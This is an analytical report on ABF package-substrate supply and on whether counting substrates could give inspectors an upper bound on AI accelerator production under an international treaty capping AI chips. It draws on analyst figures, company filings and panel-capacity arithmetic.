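# ABF substrate supply as a limit on AI accelerator production

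## What a package substrate is and why its supply limits accelerator output

A package substrate is a small, many-layered circuit board that carries one or more chips and connects them to the larger board underneath. Every high-end AI accelerator on sale today sits on one. An accelerator is a chip package for AI computing that contains one or more processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic), usually with stacks of memory beside them. Most high-end substrates have Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), an insulating film of epoxy resin and inorganic filler, between their copper layers. The Japanese company Ajinomoto introduced ABF in 1999 (Fleischer, *ABF Remains a Critical Failure Point for IC Packaging Supply Chain*, 2024).

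Substrates matter to AI governance because states may one day agree to limit accelerators. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that would let a governing council cap the total number of AI chips made each year. The cap would leave room to replace aging chips and expand modestly, but not to stockpile. States would need a way to verify that the cap was being followed. Could inspectors count the substrates a state obtained and work out from that how many accelerators it might have made?

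Counting package substrates could in principle give an estimate of accelerator output, because each finished package uses one substrate. The estimate's usefulness would depend on which substrates are counted and how good the records are.

### How an accelerator comes together

Most AI accelerators go through CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), a process run by the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calls it the most popular packaging method for these chips. TSMC has run it in volume since 2012, according to the company's *CoWoS* product page. As the name suggests, chips go onto a wafer, and pieces of that wafer then go onto substrates. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, by Hu, Liang and colleagues at TSMC, describes the middle of the sequence, from interposer to substrate. Memory makers and server makers handle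 the other steps.

1. A memory maker stacks memory dies and joins them into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Bonders, machines that place and join dies, do the stacking.
2. A chip factory makes the interposers, the thin wiring layers that will connect a processor to its HBM. Many interposers share one wafer.
3. Bonders place tested processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on the interposer wafer, on solder bumps some 30 to 60 micrometres apart.
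4. The packaging plant seals the dies in moulding compound and saws the wafer into modules. Each module is one interposer with its dies on top.
5. A bonder sets each module on a package substrate, on coarser solder bumps. The substrate enters the process here.
6. The plant fits a lid or a stiffening ring and tests the finished package. Solder balls on the underside, as TrendForce, a market-research firm, explains, then connect it to the circuit board.

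Bonders work at steps 1, 3 and 5, and their workload depends on the design. Hu and colleagues built a test package with 3 processor dies and 8 HBM stacks, so step 3 alone took 11 placements. The package used a newer kind of interposer, which has more than ten small silicon bridges set in moulding compound instead of one large sheet of silicon, and each bridge also had to be placed. The whole assembly sat on a single substrate measuring 70 by 76 millimetres.

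TSMC sells three versions of CoWoS with different interposers: a sheet of silicon, a layer of polymer and copper, and the bridge construction that Hu and colleagues tested. An inspector counting substrates can ignore the difference because all three versions are mounted on a substrate.

The substrate enters production late, and by step 5 the plant has already committed its processor dies and HBM. If substrates run short, modules pile up, and the plant can mount the backlog quickly when a delivery comes. Output in one quarter can therefore exceed the number of processor dies made in that quarter, but not the number of substrates on hand plus the number that arrive. A state can get around a limit based on substrate counts if it has stockpiled substrates, but stockpiling dies won't help. Inspectors therefore have to look for a substrate stockpile before they start counting deliveries.

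### How a substrate is made

The contacts on a module are too small and close together to connect directly to an ordinary circuit board. The substrate spreads these connections out and carries power up from the board. *IC Substrates*, a product page from the Austrian manufacturer AT&S, outlines how substrates are built.

The maker starts with a core, a stiff sheet of glass-reinforced resin with copper on both faces. It drills holes through the core and plates their walls so that current can pass from one face to the other. It then applies a sheet of build-up film to each face, and a laser burns small holes, called vias, through the film to the copper below. Next the maker coats the film with a very thin layer of copper and masks it everywhere except where the wires should run. It plates more copper into the open lines and the vias, then strips off the mask and the thin copper between the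 wires. This completes one build-up layer on each side, and the maker repeats the process with new film to add more layers.

Engineers describe the finished stack with three numbers. An 8-2-8 substrate has eight build-up layers above the core, two copper layers on the core and eight build-up layers below it, so it has been through the build-up cycle eight times. AT&S offers stacks of up to 10-2-10, with laser vias as narrow as 49 micrometres. The core is much thicker than any layer on it. *The Roles of Emerging IC Substrates* (Weis, Oggioni and colleagues, 2025), a set of conference slides from AT&S, gives 800 to 1,200 micrometres as the standard core thickness. The slides' worked example, an 8-2-8 substrate drawing 250 amperes, has 5,000 drilled holes in the core and 100,000 vias in all.

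Each of the ten cycles can spoil the piece. If a hypothetical 98 percent of pieces came through each cycle without a fault, 82 percent would survive all ten. At 95 percent per cycle, only 60 percent would. Makers can't repair the faulty pieces at final test, because a fault in the third layer, for example, is by then buried under seven more.

Makers produce many substrates on one large panel and then cut them apart, so a single defect wastes a larger share of the output when the substrates are larger. A speck of dust that ruins one substrate wastes one percent of a panel that holds a hundred small ones, but eleven percent of a panel that holds nine large ones.

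Large substrates are also hard to keep flat. Copper, resin, glass and silicon expand by different amounts when heated, so a large substrate tends to bow in the soldering oven, and where it bows, some of the module's bumps may fail to meet their pads. Weis and colleagues mapped one substrate with components buried in its core and found a height difference of about 100 micrometres across the area where the chip sits, roughly twice the width of the narrowest via. An earlier set of AT&S slides, *Advanced IC Substrates for Heterogeneous Integration* (Leitgeb, Mokkapati and Beica, 2023), ties low warpage directly to assembly yield, the share of packages that work after assembly. The same slides show the industry moving towards substrates as large as 100 millimetres square with more than 20 layers, which are harder to keep flat. Makers reduce warpage with stiffer cores and with T-glass, a glass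 cloth that expands very little.

For these reasons, a factory that makes millions of laptop-processor substrates may be able to make very few for accelerators, and a newcomer can't start production just by buying the machines.

The main makers are Ibiden and Shinko in Japan, Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus in Taiwan, Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea, and AT&S. Fleischer adds Kyocera and says the eight together hold more than 85 percent of the market. In a notice for a 2025 symposium, the engineers' association IEEE described the volume makers of build-up substrates as based entirely in Asia. AT&S has its large substrate plants there, but its head office is elsewhere. An inspector could manage to visit this many firms, but their capacity is changing. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, reports that Ibiden alone plans to spend 500 billion yen (about US$3.3 billion) over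 three years from fiscal 2026 to expand its package-substrate production.

### One package, one substrate

The whole method rests on one inequality. Take some period, say a year. Let $S_0$ be the number of good, suitable substrates that a state's packaging plants hold at the start, including any already under unfinished packages. Let $R$ be the number they receive during the year, and $N$ the number of accelerator packages they finish. Then

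$$N \le S_0 + R$$

A substrate is "good" if it passed its maker's final test and "suitable" if it fits an accelerator. Few substrates are suitable, because a substrate's pads have to match the bumps of one particular module.

Each package that fails final test has used a substrate and added nothing to $N$, so failures only push true output further below the limit, and the inequality still holds. It could fail if a plant could lift a bad module off its substrate and mount another, because one substrate might then be used twice. That looks impractical at scale, since hardened resin glues the module down across its whole underside, but an inspector should ask what happens to rejects.

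The inequality counts packages, and much confusion comes from counting dies or boards instead. Nvidia's Blackwell generation puts two processor dies in one package, which is one accelerator on one substrate, even if a press release lists two dies. Counting boards gives too low a number. Scher and colleagues mention Nvidia's eight-way H100 servers, in which eight separate packages share a board, so one board in a purchasing record represents eight accelerators and eight substrates. Their other example, the GB200 NVL72, is a rack with 72 accelerator packages, and therefore 72 accelerator substrates and 144 processor dies. The rack also contains ordinary processors and switch chips on their own substrates, which the count must exclude.

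The same number of packages can also provide different amounts of computing power, which is what a treaty would ultimately aim to limit. Scher and colleagues measure capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A limit of 100,000 packages allows 100,000 H100-equivalents if every package is an H100, and 250,000 if each does two and a half times the work. An inspector who can't tell which chips went onto the substrates has to assume they were the most powerful chips that fit.

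### Upper bound and slack

If the inputs are right, true output cannot exceed the upper bound $S_0 + R$. Slack is this bound divided by true output. A slack of 1 means the two are equal, and a larger slack means the bound is looser.

In a hypothetical example, a state's packaging plants start the year with 20,000 suitable substrates and receive 190,000 more. They mount modules on 175,000 of them and have 35,000 left at the end of December. Of the 175,000 packages, 96 percent pass final test, so the state's actual output is 168,000 accelerators. The conclusions inspectors can draw about that output depend on what they can see.

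| What inspectors know | Upper bound | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock, and that the suppliers could make 400,000 a year | 420,000 | 2.5 |
| Opening stock and good substrates delivered | 210,000 | 1.25 |
| Opening stock, deliveries and closing stock | 175,000 | 1.04 |

All three bounds are correct. Suppose the treaty allows 200,000 accelerators a year. The state has complied, but only the inspectors in the last row can confirm it. Those in the second row have a bound slightly above the limit, and the extra substrates may be sitting in a warehouse, as 35,000 of them are. An upper bound can show that a state complied, but not that it broke the limit, so the main problem with a loose bound is that it leaves compliant states under suspicion.

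Incorrect inputs cause more serious errors than imprecise ones. If the delivery records leave out 40,000 substrates, the calculation in the last row gives 135,000, well under the 168,000 accelerators that exist, and inspectors would certify a false figure. The cruder calculation in the first row would still hold after an omission of that size.

Slack is useful for rehearsing inspections on past years for which someone has since worked out how many accelerators were made. Nobody can compute it during a real inspection, because true output is still unknown.

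### What treaty proposals would monitor

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could use a chip factory's floor area, or its number of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, to estimate the most chips it could have produced. Counting substrates applies the same logic to a different kind of evidence. A machine can stand idle for half the year, so a count of machines shows only what a plant could have made at full capacity. Each substrate is used permanently in one package, so a count of substrates limits how many packages could have been made from them.

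Other proposals spread the monitoring along the supply chain. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would track new AI chips from the start of fabrication, covering HBM and logic die production, testing, packaging and assembly. It also covers the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals and sort their policies into categories. Those for newly made chips include factory inspections, production tracking, production caps and export controls. To argue that tracking is feasible, they cite TSMC's dominance in CoWoS packaging and advanced logic, the fact that only three companies make HBM, and ASML's monopoly on EUV machines. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, focus instead on six layers of checks on what chips are doing and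 whether anyone has hidden a data centre.

Package substrates appear on none of these lists. The closest match is a broader category, "raw materials and component parts", in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Scher and Thiergart propose that intelligence agencies and an international body track this category, in addition to a registry of production sites and documented custody of components. They rate this tracking as moderately feasible within one to three years, but they doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking, and they leave the details to future work.

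The omission makes sense because these papers look for the narrowest points in the supply chain, and eight substrate makers are harder to monitor than one maker of EUV machines. Processors and network chips unrelated to AI also use substrates. An inspector posted in a packaging plant, as the draft treaty would allow, can count finished accelerators directly.

But that last argument assumes that inspectors see every packaging plant and that the plants keep honest records. Substrate deliveries create a second set of records, usually held by a different company and often in a different country. A packaging company hiding a tenth of its output would also need its substrate supplier to hide the matching sales. These records also cover the years before any treaty, when there were no inspections. Scher and Thiergart's doubt about tracking raw materials applies less to substrates, because resin can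 go into many products, while a substrate made for one accelerator fits only that accelerator.

Records of past production would help account for untraced chips, a problem that Koopmanschap and Barten describe. They cite Epoch AI's figures, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million or so to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Subtracting the chips that inspectors have located from an upper bound on total production would cap the number that could still be hidden. This works only if the bound is very close to true production. If true production was 20.2 million, a bound 1.25 times that number would overshoot by about 5 million chips, more than the whole untraced remainder. A bound 1.05 times true production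 would overshoot by about 1 million.

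## Choosing which substrates to count and finding the numbers

The inequality $N \le S_0 + R$ covers only suitable substrates, so an inspector has to decide which ones are suitable before counting. The sorting rule should err towards counting too many, because leaving out an accelerator substrate can make the bound false, while counting a network-switch substrate by mistake only loosens it.

### Sorting by size and layer count

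Accelerators need large substrates, and anyone with a finished package can measure its substrate. The table compares the substrates of four Nvidia accelerators with the range sold for various uses.

| Chip or use | Body size (mm) | Area (cm²) | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | 54.7 × 55.8 | 30.5 | – |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 81.5 × 74.8 | 61.0 | – |
| Nvidia Rubin | 100 × 91 | 91.0 | 18–20 |
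| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 153 × 77.5 | 118.6 | – |
| PC processors | 20–70 a side | 4–49 | 6–16 |
| Car and robot chips | 23–70 a side | 5–49 | 6–16 |
| Switch and other network chips | 21–110 a side | 4–121 | 8–20 |
| Server processors and accelerators together | 35–120 a side | 12–144 | 8–26 |

The Nvidia dimensions come from KGI's *ABF 載板 2027-28 供不應求缺口擴大* (2026), a Taiwanese broker's report on the substrate industry, which credits the consultancy Prismark. The areas in the lower four rows assume square substrates. KGI gives a layer count only for Rubin. Eighteen layers corresponds to an 8-2-8 stack and 20 layers to a 9-2-9.

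Broker figures need checking. KGI puts the growth in substrate area from Blackwell to Rubin at 71 percent, but its own dimensions give 49 percent. Body size is easy to verify, since an inspector can measure an AMD Instinct accelerator or a Google TPU with calipers and one finished package. Counting layers is harder, because the inspector has to cut through a substrate and look at the edge under a microscope, or get the design file from the maker.

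A threshold of 25 square centimetres, the area of a 50-millimetre square, includes all four Nvidia chips, but also the largest PC and car chips and many server processors and switch chips. A threshold of 50 square centimetres excludes every PC and car chip in the table, but it also excludes Hopper. An inspector who used it for the years when Nvidia was making Hopper would get a false bound on accelerator production.

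Adding a minimum layer count doesn't solve the problem. Substrates for PC and car chips have at most 16 layers, so a minimum of 18 would exclude them and keep Rubin's. But substrates for accelerators and server processors can have as few as eight layers, so the minimum would also exclude an accelerator substrate with, for example, 14. Substrates for large switch chips have up to 20 layers, as many as Rubin's, and would still be counted.

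So no combination of size and layer count separates accelerators from server processors and switch chips. The safest simple rule for the chips in the table is to count every substrate larger than 25 square centimetres, whatever its layer count, and then subtract other products only when their makers can show that they aren't accelerators.

The pads on top of a substrate give a better clue than its outline. A lithography machine can print only about 8.5 square centimetres of silicon in one exposure, an area engineers call one reticle. A processor made as a single ordinary die can't be larger than that, and neither can its field of pads. Hopper's interposer measures 35 by 46 millimetres, or 1.9 reticles, and KGI gives 7.4 reticles for Rubin Ultra's. A substrate with one unbroken field of pads larger than a reticle therefore probably carries an interposer or something similar. Checking for this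 would quickly clear many switch and server chips, but not all of them, since a switch designer could also use an interposer. An accelerator designer could also avoid the test by placing several dies directly on the substrate.

The overlap in size between substrates for server processors and those for AI chips will probably grow. HSBC, whose analysts follow the Taiwanese makers, wrote in April 2026 that both kinds are getting larger. A threshold of 25 square centimetres would still include the large accelerators, but it would also include more server processors each year.

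### How much of the supply goes to AI

The bound gets looser as more server and network substrates pass the threshold. KGI and HSBC have each estimated what the world's ABF substrates are used for. Their figures for 2026 and 2028 are forecasts.

| Share of ABF substrate demand, percent | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, KGI | 22 | 41 | 59 |
| AI processors and custom AI chips, HSBC | 21 | 27 | 36 |
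| Other servers, telecoms and high-performance computing, KGI | 31 | 32 | 25 |
| Servers, HSBC | 41 | 45 | 49 |
| PCs, KGI | 42 | 24 | 14 |
| PCs and gaming graphics chips, HSBC | 35 | 25 | 14 |

KGI's shares refer to substrate area. HSBC measures supply in square feet, so its demand shares presumably refer to area as well.

The two nearly agree on PCs for 2026 and 2028, but they disagree about how to divide the rest between AI and servers, and an inspector would have to make that same division. Some of the gap may come from labels, since KGI's "AI Server" category could include the ordinary processors in the same machines as the accelerators.

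But KGI's forecast for 2028 is also inconsistent with its own growth rates. KGI expects total demand to grow 39 percent a year from 2025 to 2028 and AI demand to grow 63 percent a year. Those rates would raise AI's share from 22 percent to about 35 percent, which is close to HSBC's 36 percent and far below KGI's 59 percent. For accelerators alone, HSBC's lower figures seem the better estimate.

These shares give a rough idea of the slack. Suppose that in 2026 a size threshold excluded every PC substrate but included every server and network substrate. With HSBC's figures, the inspector would count 72 units of area for every 27 that went to accelerators, a slack of 2.7. With KGI's, the inspector would count 73 for every 41, a slack of 1.8. The slack would be larger if measured in pieces and the other substrates were smaller than accelerator substrates. If they were half the size on average,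 HSBC's figures would give a slack of 4.3.

Without a threshold, most of the substrates counted would be for PC chips. Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, estimates that one advanced AI chip uses roughly ten times as much ABF as a PC chip. If the same ratio held for area, KGI's 2026 shares would imply about six PC substrates for every accelerator substrate. The real number is probably lower, because some of the tenfold difference comes from extra layers rather than greater area.

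Counterpoint Research expects AI-related uses to account for more than 50 percent of the substrate market's value by 2030, and PCs to fall below 20 percent, from more than half in the 2010s. Its AI total includes servers and networking, so accelerators alone would have a smaller share. KGI reported in July 2026 that AI products already brought in 60 percent of Unimicron's ABF revenue. It gave a similar figure for Nan Ya PCB, but with data-centre switches included.

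### Three grades of data

Once inspectors know which substrates to count, they need someone's records. Three kinds of figures are available in principle, and the more precise ones are harder to get.

| Data | Who holds it | Access an inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nameplate capacity, in area | Makers, equipment suppliers, market analysts | Published estimates, or a visit to the plant |
| Total units shipped | Makers, their auditors, customs offices | Company accounts or trade records |
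| Part-number counts | Makers, packaging plants, chip designers | A legal right to confidential customer records |

Nameplate capacity is the hardest figure to falsify, because plating lines and factory halls are difficult to hide. Inspectors still have to ask what a company means by "capacity". It may mean what the installed machines can make, or what the building could make if it were full of machines, which can be about three times as much. The figure is given in square metres or panels, so converting it to accelerators requires calculating how many substrates fit on a panel.

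Total units shipped avoids that conversion because it already counts pieces, and it excludes idle capacity. But every large maker also produces other substrates, so its total mixes a few accelerator substrates with many small ones. The figure would be nearly ideal for a maker that produced only accelerator substrates.

Counting substrates by part number solves the sorting problem, because each part number belongs to one chip design. The maker's production database already tracks panels by product. Makers sell mainly to packaging companies, but the chip designer specifies the substrate and sometimes reserves the capacity. An inspector can therefore compare the maker's shipping records with the packaging plant's receipts and the designer's forecasts.

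For some chips, very few companies hold these records. In *High-end ABF substrate yields remain headache for Unimicron* (March 2024), Kang and Shen reported that Unimicron was the second ABF supplier to win Nvidia's approval, presumably after Ibiden. Two firms' databases might therefore record nearly all the substrates for Nvidia accelerators made up to then, and checking them would be a much smaller job than auditing every substrate maker.

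One chip may have several part numbers, because designs go through revisions and each supplier may use its own numbering. An inspector who missed one would get a false bound. A maker could also cheat by shipping accelerator substrates under a switch chip's part number. Inspectors could catch this by taking random pieces from outgoing boxes and comparing their pads with the design file, but they would need access to the warehouse as well as the database.

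The count should use shipments, not orders. When supply is short, customers sometimes order the same goods from two suppliers and cancel one order later. DIGITIMES's *News tagged Unimicron* (2026) lists an October report in which Unimicron warned of this double-booking in AI circuit boards. Counting duplicate orders could make an upper bound very loose, though still true, just when accelerator production was growing fastest.

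### What Taiwanese makers publish

Inspectors without access to confidential records have to start from public filings. Until recently, Taiwan required public companies to include a production table in their annual reports. The form for this table appears to be *附表十七 最近二年度生產量值表*. Its 2021 version has a row for each main product and columns for capacity, output and value in each of the last two years. It defines capacity as what existing equipment can produce in normal operation, after allowing for necessary stoppages and holidays.

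That definition matches nameplate capacity, and it creates two difficulties. A factory that works through its holidays can exceed its stated capacity, so an inspector who uses the figure as a limit should add a margin. Companies may also combine the capacities of products that can replace one another on the production line, if they say so in a note. The same lines can often make ABF substrates for PCs and accelerators, so a company could report one capacity for both.

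Companies no longer have to include the table of production and sales volumes in their annual reports, starting with the reports for 2024. The regulator changed the rules on 1 August 2024, according to the accounting firm KPMG's guide to shareholder meetings, *114 年公開發行公司股東會應注意事項* (2024). Reports for earlier years should still contain the tables, which could help with an audit of past production.

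A similar table remains in *附表四十五 最近二年度生產量值表*, a form from December 2023 that adds a column for capacity utilisation. The form appears to belong to the rules for prospectuses, the documents that companies issue when they sell new securities. If so, companies publish these figures only when they raise money, which may happen fairly often during an AI boom. In 2026 Unimicron sought up to $1.4 billion from a share sale, according to The Next Web's *Taiwan’s Unimicron seeks up to $1.4bn as AI lifts the chip-substrate makers*.

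Sustainability reports are a more regular source. The Taiwan Stock Exchange (TWSE) requires every listed company to publish one from 2025 onward, starting with figures for 2024. The list of indicators for makers of electronic components, *附表一之十二 永續揭露指標* (2024), mostly covers energy, water, waste and accidents, but its eighth item is the output of main products by category, in units that depend on the type of product. Output therefore remains public, but an inspector would learn little about accelerators from a category as broad as "substrates".

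KGI gives unit figures for two of the Taiwanese makers. Nan Ya PCB could make 41 million ABF substrates a month in 2022, or 492 million a year. That is about 24 times Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock of frontier AI chips, so an upper bound on accelerators based on Nan Ya PCB's total capacity would be correct but far too high to be useful.

Kinsus planned for 40 million ABF substrates a month in 2026, rising to 50, 65 and 80 million over the next three years. HSBC separately reports a 25 percent increase in Kinsus's capacity by 2027, which fits the planned rise from 40 to 50 million.

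KGI expects Kinsus to have revenue of NT$54.2 billion in 2026, with 46 percent of it from ABF substrates, and to use 90 percent of its ABF capacity on average. That works out to NT$24.9 billion for 432 million pieces, or about NT$58 each, less than two US dollars. Such a low price suggests that most of the pieces are very small, or that the "units" are a standard size used for planning and not real products. An inspector would have to ask Kinsus which it is before using the unit count.

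Disclosing capacity to make large substrates would be more useful. KGI says more than half of Nan Ya PCB's ABF capacity can now handle large body sizes, but doesn't say what size counts as large. It also says any new capacity will probably have to wait until 2029.

### Ibiden and the makers' shares

Ibiden discloses less about quantities than the Taiwanese firms do. In *Agentic AI Is Pulling CPUs Back Into the Spotlight*, Zafar reports two forecasts from Ibiden's results for the year to March 2026. Ibiden expects its electronics division, which includes substrates, to earn 330 billion yen in the following year. It also expects its production load to be 1.8 times the 2024 level in calendar 2026 and 2.4 times that level by 2028.

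An inspector who learned the actual load for 2024 could use an index like this to calculate the load for every later year. But the number of substrates could grow more slowly than the load. If a plant switched entirely from Blackwell to Rubin substrates, each one would take up 49 percent more area, so a load 1.8 times as large, measured in area, would mean only about 1.2 times as many substrates. Ibiden also expects server processors to contribute to the growth, so not all of the increase would go to accelerators.

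Analysts' estimates of each maker's share fill some of the gap, though they differ more than one might hope.

| Share of ABF capacity, percent | KGI, 2025 | KGI, 2026 | HSBC, 2025 | HSBC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unimicron | 24 | 28 | 28 | 33 |
| Ibiden | 23 | 27 | 21 | 24 |
| AT&S | 12 | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | 12 | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| Nan Ya PCB | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Shinko | 8 | 7 | 13 | 11 |
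| Kinsus | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Zhen Ding | 2 | 3 | – | – |

HSBC's model covers only seven makers, which raises each maker's share a little. That can't explain the gap between the two estimates of Shinko's share of 2025 capacity, which are 8 and 13 percent. An inspector who relied on published capacity figures for a single firm could easily be wrong by half.

The estimates are closer for the two leaders combined. KGI estimates that Unimicron and Ibiden together have about 52 percent of world ABF capacity, with yearly figures ranging from 47 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2026. HSBC estimates 49 and 57 percent for the same years. Inspectors who visited only these two companies would therefore see about half of the world's capacity. They would probably see a larger share of accelerator substrates, given the two firms' position with Nvidia, but capacity shares alone aren't enough to determine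 how much larger.

The other half matters because the list of suppliers is growing. Zhen Ding, a Taiwanese circuit-board maker, has a small share, yet KGI expects it to invest $4.3 billion in ABF substrates from 2025 to 2028, more than any other maker. HSBC thinks shortages may push customers towards second-tier suppliers like Zhen Ding for their less demanding AI chips. An inspection plan that named today's main suppliers would need regular updates, since leaving out any supplier would make the bound too low.

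### Working back from revenue

When no unit counts are available, dividing revenue by average price gives a rough estimate of the number of units sold. Taiwanese companies publish their revenue every month, and TWSE's *Unimicron Technology Corp* (2026) lists Unimicron's back to February 2021. In January 2026 the company's revenue was NT$12.8 billion, 34 percent more than a year earlier. That figure covers everything Unimicron sells, including ordinary circuit boards, and it doesn't show whether the company shipped more pieces, larger pieces or more expensive ones.

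To get closer to a count of accelerator substrates, an inspector has to isolate the revenue from AI products. Unimicron's revenue was NT$37.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, of which 48 percent, or NT$18.0 billion, came from ABF substrates, according to KGI. AI products made up 60 percent of ABF revenue by July. If their share was the same in the first quarter, they brought in about NT$10.8 billion. That would be 3.6 million substrates at a hypothetical price of NT$3,000 each, or 5.4 million at NT$2,000.

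The price matters as much as the revenue, and it is usually a trade secret. An upper bound requires the lowest price at which any accelerator substrate sold, because a price that is too high makes the count too low. The price and revenue should also come from the same period. KGI expected substrate prices to rise by more than 10 percent in each of the last two quarters of 2026, which compounds to at least 21 percent. If that happened, dividing December's revenue by June's price would make the count at least 21 percent too high, which is safe for an upper bound, but dividing June's revenue by December's price would make it at least 17 percent too low.

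Product mix can distort the result even when prices don't change. For example, a hypothetical maker sells PC substrates for NT$150 and accelerator substrates for NT$3,000.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PC substrates sold | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Accelerator substrates sold | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Revenue | NT$300 million | NT$420 million |
| Total pieces sold | 1,050,000 | 900,000 |
| Revenue divided by year 1's average price | 1,050,000 | 1,470,000 |

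The estimate in the last row rises by 40 percent, but the maker sold 14 percent fewer pieces overall and twice as many accelerator substrates. An analyst who used last year's average price would miss both changes.

A more careful calculation ignores the average. The inspector treats all revenue as if it came from accelerator substrates and divides it by their lowest price, NT$3,000. This gives valid upper bounds of 100,000 in the first year and 140,000 in the second, and the slack falls from 2.0 to 1.4 as accelerators become a larger share of the business. With Unimicron's NT$18.0 billion of ABF revenue, the same method would give 6.0 million substrates for the quarter, or 1.7 times the estimate from AI revenue alone. That is much tighter than a count of all ABF pieces would be for a maker like Kinsus, because small substrates add a lot to a count of pieces but little to revenue. However,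 the inspector must know the lowest price, which means seeing at least some of the contracts.

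## Converting factory capacity into accelerator-size substrates

An inspector who has seen neither shipping records nor contracts can start from the factory instead. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

$$G = P \times k \times Y$$

A factory makes $G = PkY$ good substrates in a year, where $P$ is the number of panels it starts, $k$ is the number of substrates that fit on each panel, and $Y$ is the yield. A factory that starts 100,000 panels a year, with 20 substrates per panel and a yield of 70 percent, makes 1.4 million good substrates.

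To set a ceiling on $R$, the number of substrates a state's packaging plants receive, the inspector adds up $G$ for every maker that could supply the state, plus any finished substrates and half-built panels those makers held when the year began. For an upper bound, each input should take its most generous physically plausible value. A best estimate would use likelier values and will often be much smaller.

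### Fitting substrates onto a panel

Semiconductor Engineering's *The Rise Of Panel-Level Packaging* says substrate makers favour panels of 510 by 515 millimetres, but I-Connect007's *Happy's Tech Talk #23* calls 600 millimetres square the new standard. An inspector should therefore measure a panel at each plant. The examples below use 510 by 515 millimetres.

Makers can't use the whole panel, because machines need an edge to grip and cameras need alignment marks. SemiAnalysis describes an Intel test package that measures 240 millimetres on each side and fills a quarter of a panel. Two of these side by side take up 480 millimetres, which leaves at most 15 millimetres at each edge of a 510-millimetre panel. A border of 10 millimetres is therefore a reasonable assumption.

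The table shows how many substrates fit in plain rows and columns, ignoring the width of the saw cuts. The PC substrate size is assumed, from the middle of the range for PC processors.

| Substrate | Size (mm) | Positions, no border | Positions, 10 mm border | Panel area divided by substrate area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 100 × 91 | 25 | 20 | 28.9 |
| Rubin Ultra | 153 × 77.5 | 18 | 18 | 22.2 |
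| Blackwell | 81.5 × 74.8 | 36 | 36 | 43.1 |
| PC processor | 40 × 40 | 144 | 144 | 164.2 |

Dividing the panel area by the substrate area, as in the last column, always overestimates the number of substrates. For Rubin, the result is 44 percent above the 20 that fit inside the border. The usable area measures 490 by 495 millimetres, and five Rubin substrates need 500 millimetres along their longer sides, so only four fit in that direction. Small substrates waste less of the panel, and the overestimate for the PC processor is only 14 percent.

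The number of substrates per panel also changes in jumps. Widening the border from 10 to 15 millimetres leaves the Rubin count at 20 but cuts the Blackwell count from 36 to 30. Rubin Ultra's substrate has 30 percent more area than Rubin's, yet a panel holds only two fewer because the longer shape fits well. On a 600-millimetre panel with a 10-millimetre border, the Rubin count would rise from 20 to 30, although the panel has only 37 percent more area.

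A maker can fit more substrates than a plain grid allows by turning some sideways. Four columns of five Rubin substrates, plus a fifth column of four turned by 90 degrees, fit inside the 10-millimetre border and make 24. An upper bound that assumes 20 could therefore be too low. Assuming 25 is safe because no arrangement can fit more, since six substrates in a row would need 546 millimetres even with their short sides end to end.

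### Why extra layers reduce the number of panels

The number of panels a factory can start depends on what it is making. Each build-up cycle sends the panel through lamination, laser drilling and copper plating again, and takes machine time that another panel could have used. If those machines are the bottleneck, then

$$P = \frac{C}{n}$$

where $C$ is the number of passes through build-up that the line can do in a year and $n$ is the number of passes each panel needs. A line that can do a million passes can start 250,000 panels of a 4-2-4 design, but only 125,000 of an 8-2-8 design and 100,000 of a 10-2-10 design.

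Rubin's 18 to 20 layers require eight or nine passes. Some large substrates need more. An I-Connect007 (2023) item on AI server substrates described the conventional design as symmetrical, with more than ten ABF layers on each side. An upper bound on the substrate count should assume the fewest passes that any accelerator substrate in the count could need.

Adding build-up layers reduces a factory's output less when build-up is not the slowest step. A maker drills the core and tests the finished substrate only once, however many layers it has. If core drilling were the slowest step, a few more layers would not reduce output until build-up became slower than drilling.

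Published capacity figures may be counts of passes, even when they are given in "panels". Zhen Ding's substrate subsidiary measures capacity and output at its Shenzhen ABF plant by the build-up stage. By that measure, the plant's output was 727,000 panels in 2025, but the company sold about 123,000 panels of ABF substrates. If both numbers counted whole panels, the company would have sold 17 percent of what it made.

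More likely, the plant counts a panel each time it goes through build-up. If panels averaged five passes, 727,000 passes would complete about 145,000 panels, and the company would have sold 85 percent of them. The average can't have been much above 5.9, because the plant would then have finished fewer panels than the company sold. Mistaking these passes for finished panels would overstate the plant's potential output of Rubin-size substrates eightfold.

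### The yield of large substrates

Public reports rank the makers' yields but don't give percentages. Kang and Shen reported in March 2024 that Unimicron's yields on high-end ABF substrates were still lower than Ibiden's. KGI puts the two companies' 2026 capacity shares within a percentage point of each other, so a yield gap can affect their relative output more than the difference in capacity. If Ibiden's yield were a hypothetical 80 percent and Unimicron's 60, Ibiden would get a third more usable substrates from the same number of panels.

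Yield falls as substrates get larger and have more layers. Onto Innovation's *Addressing the ABF substrate shortage with in line monitoring* also links higher layer counts to lower yield. Counterpoint Research expects the actual supply of AI-grade substrates to be smaller than it appears because many turn out defective.

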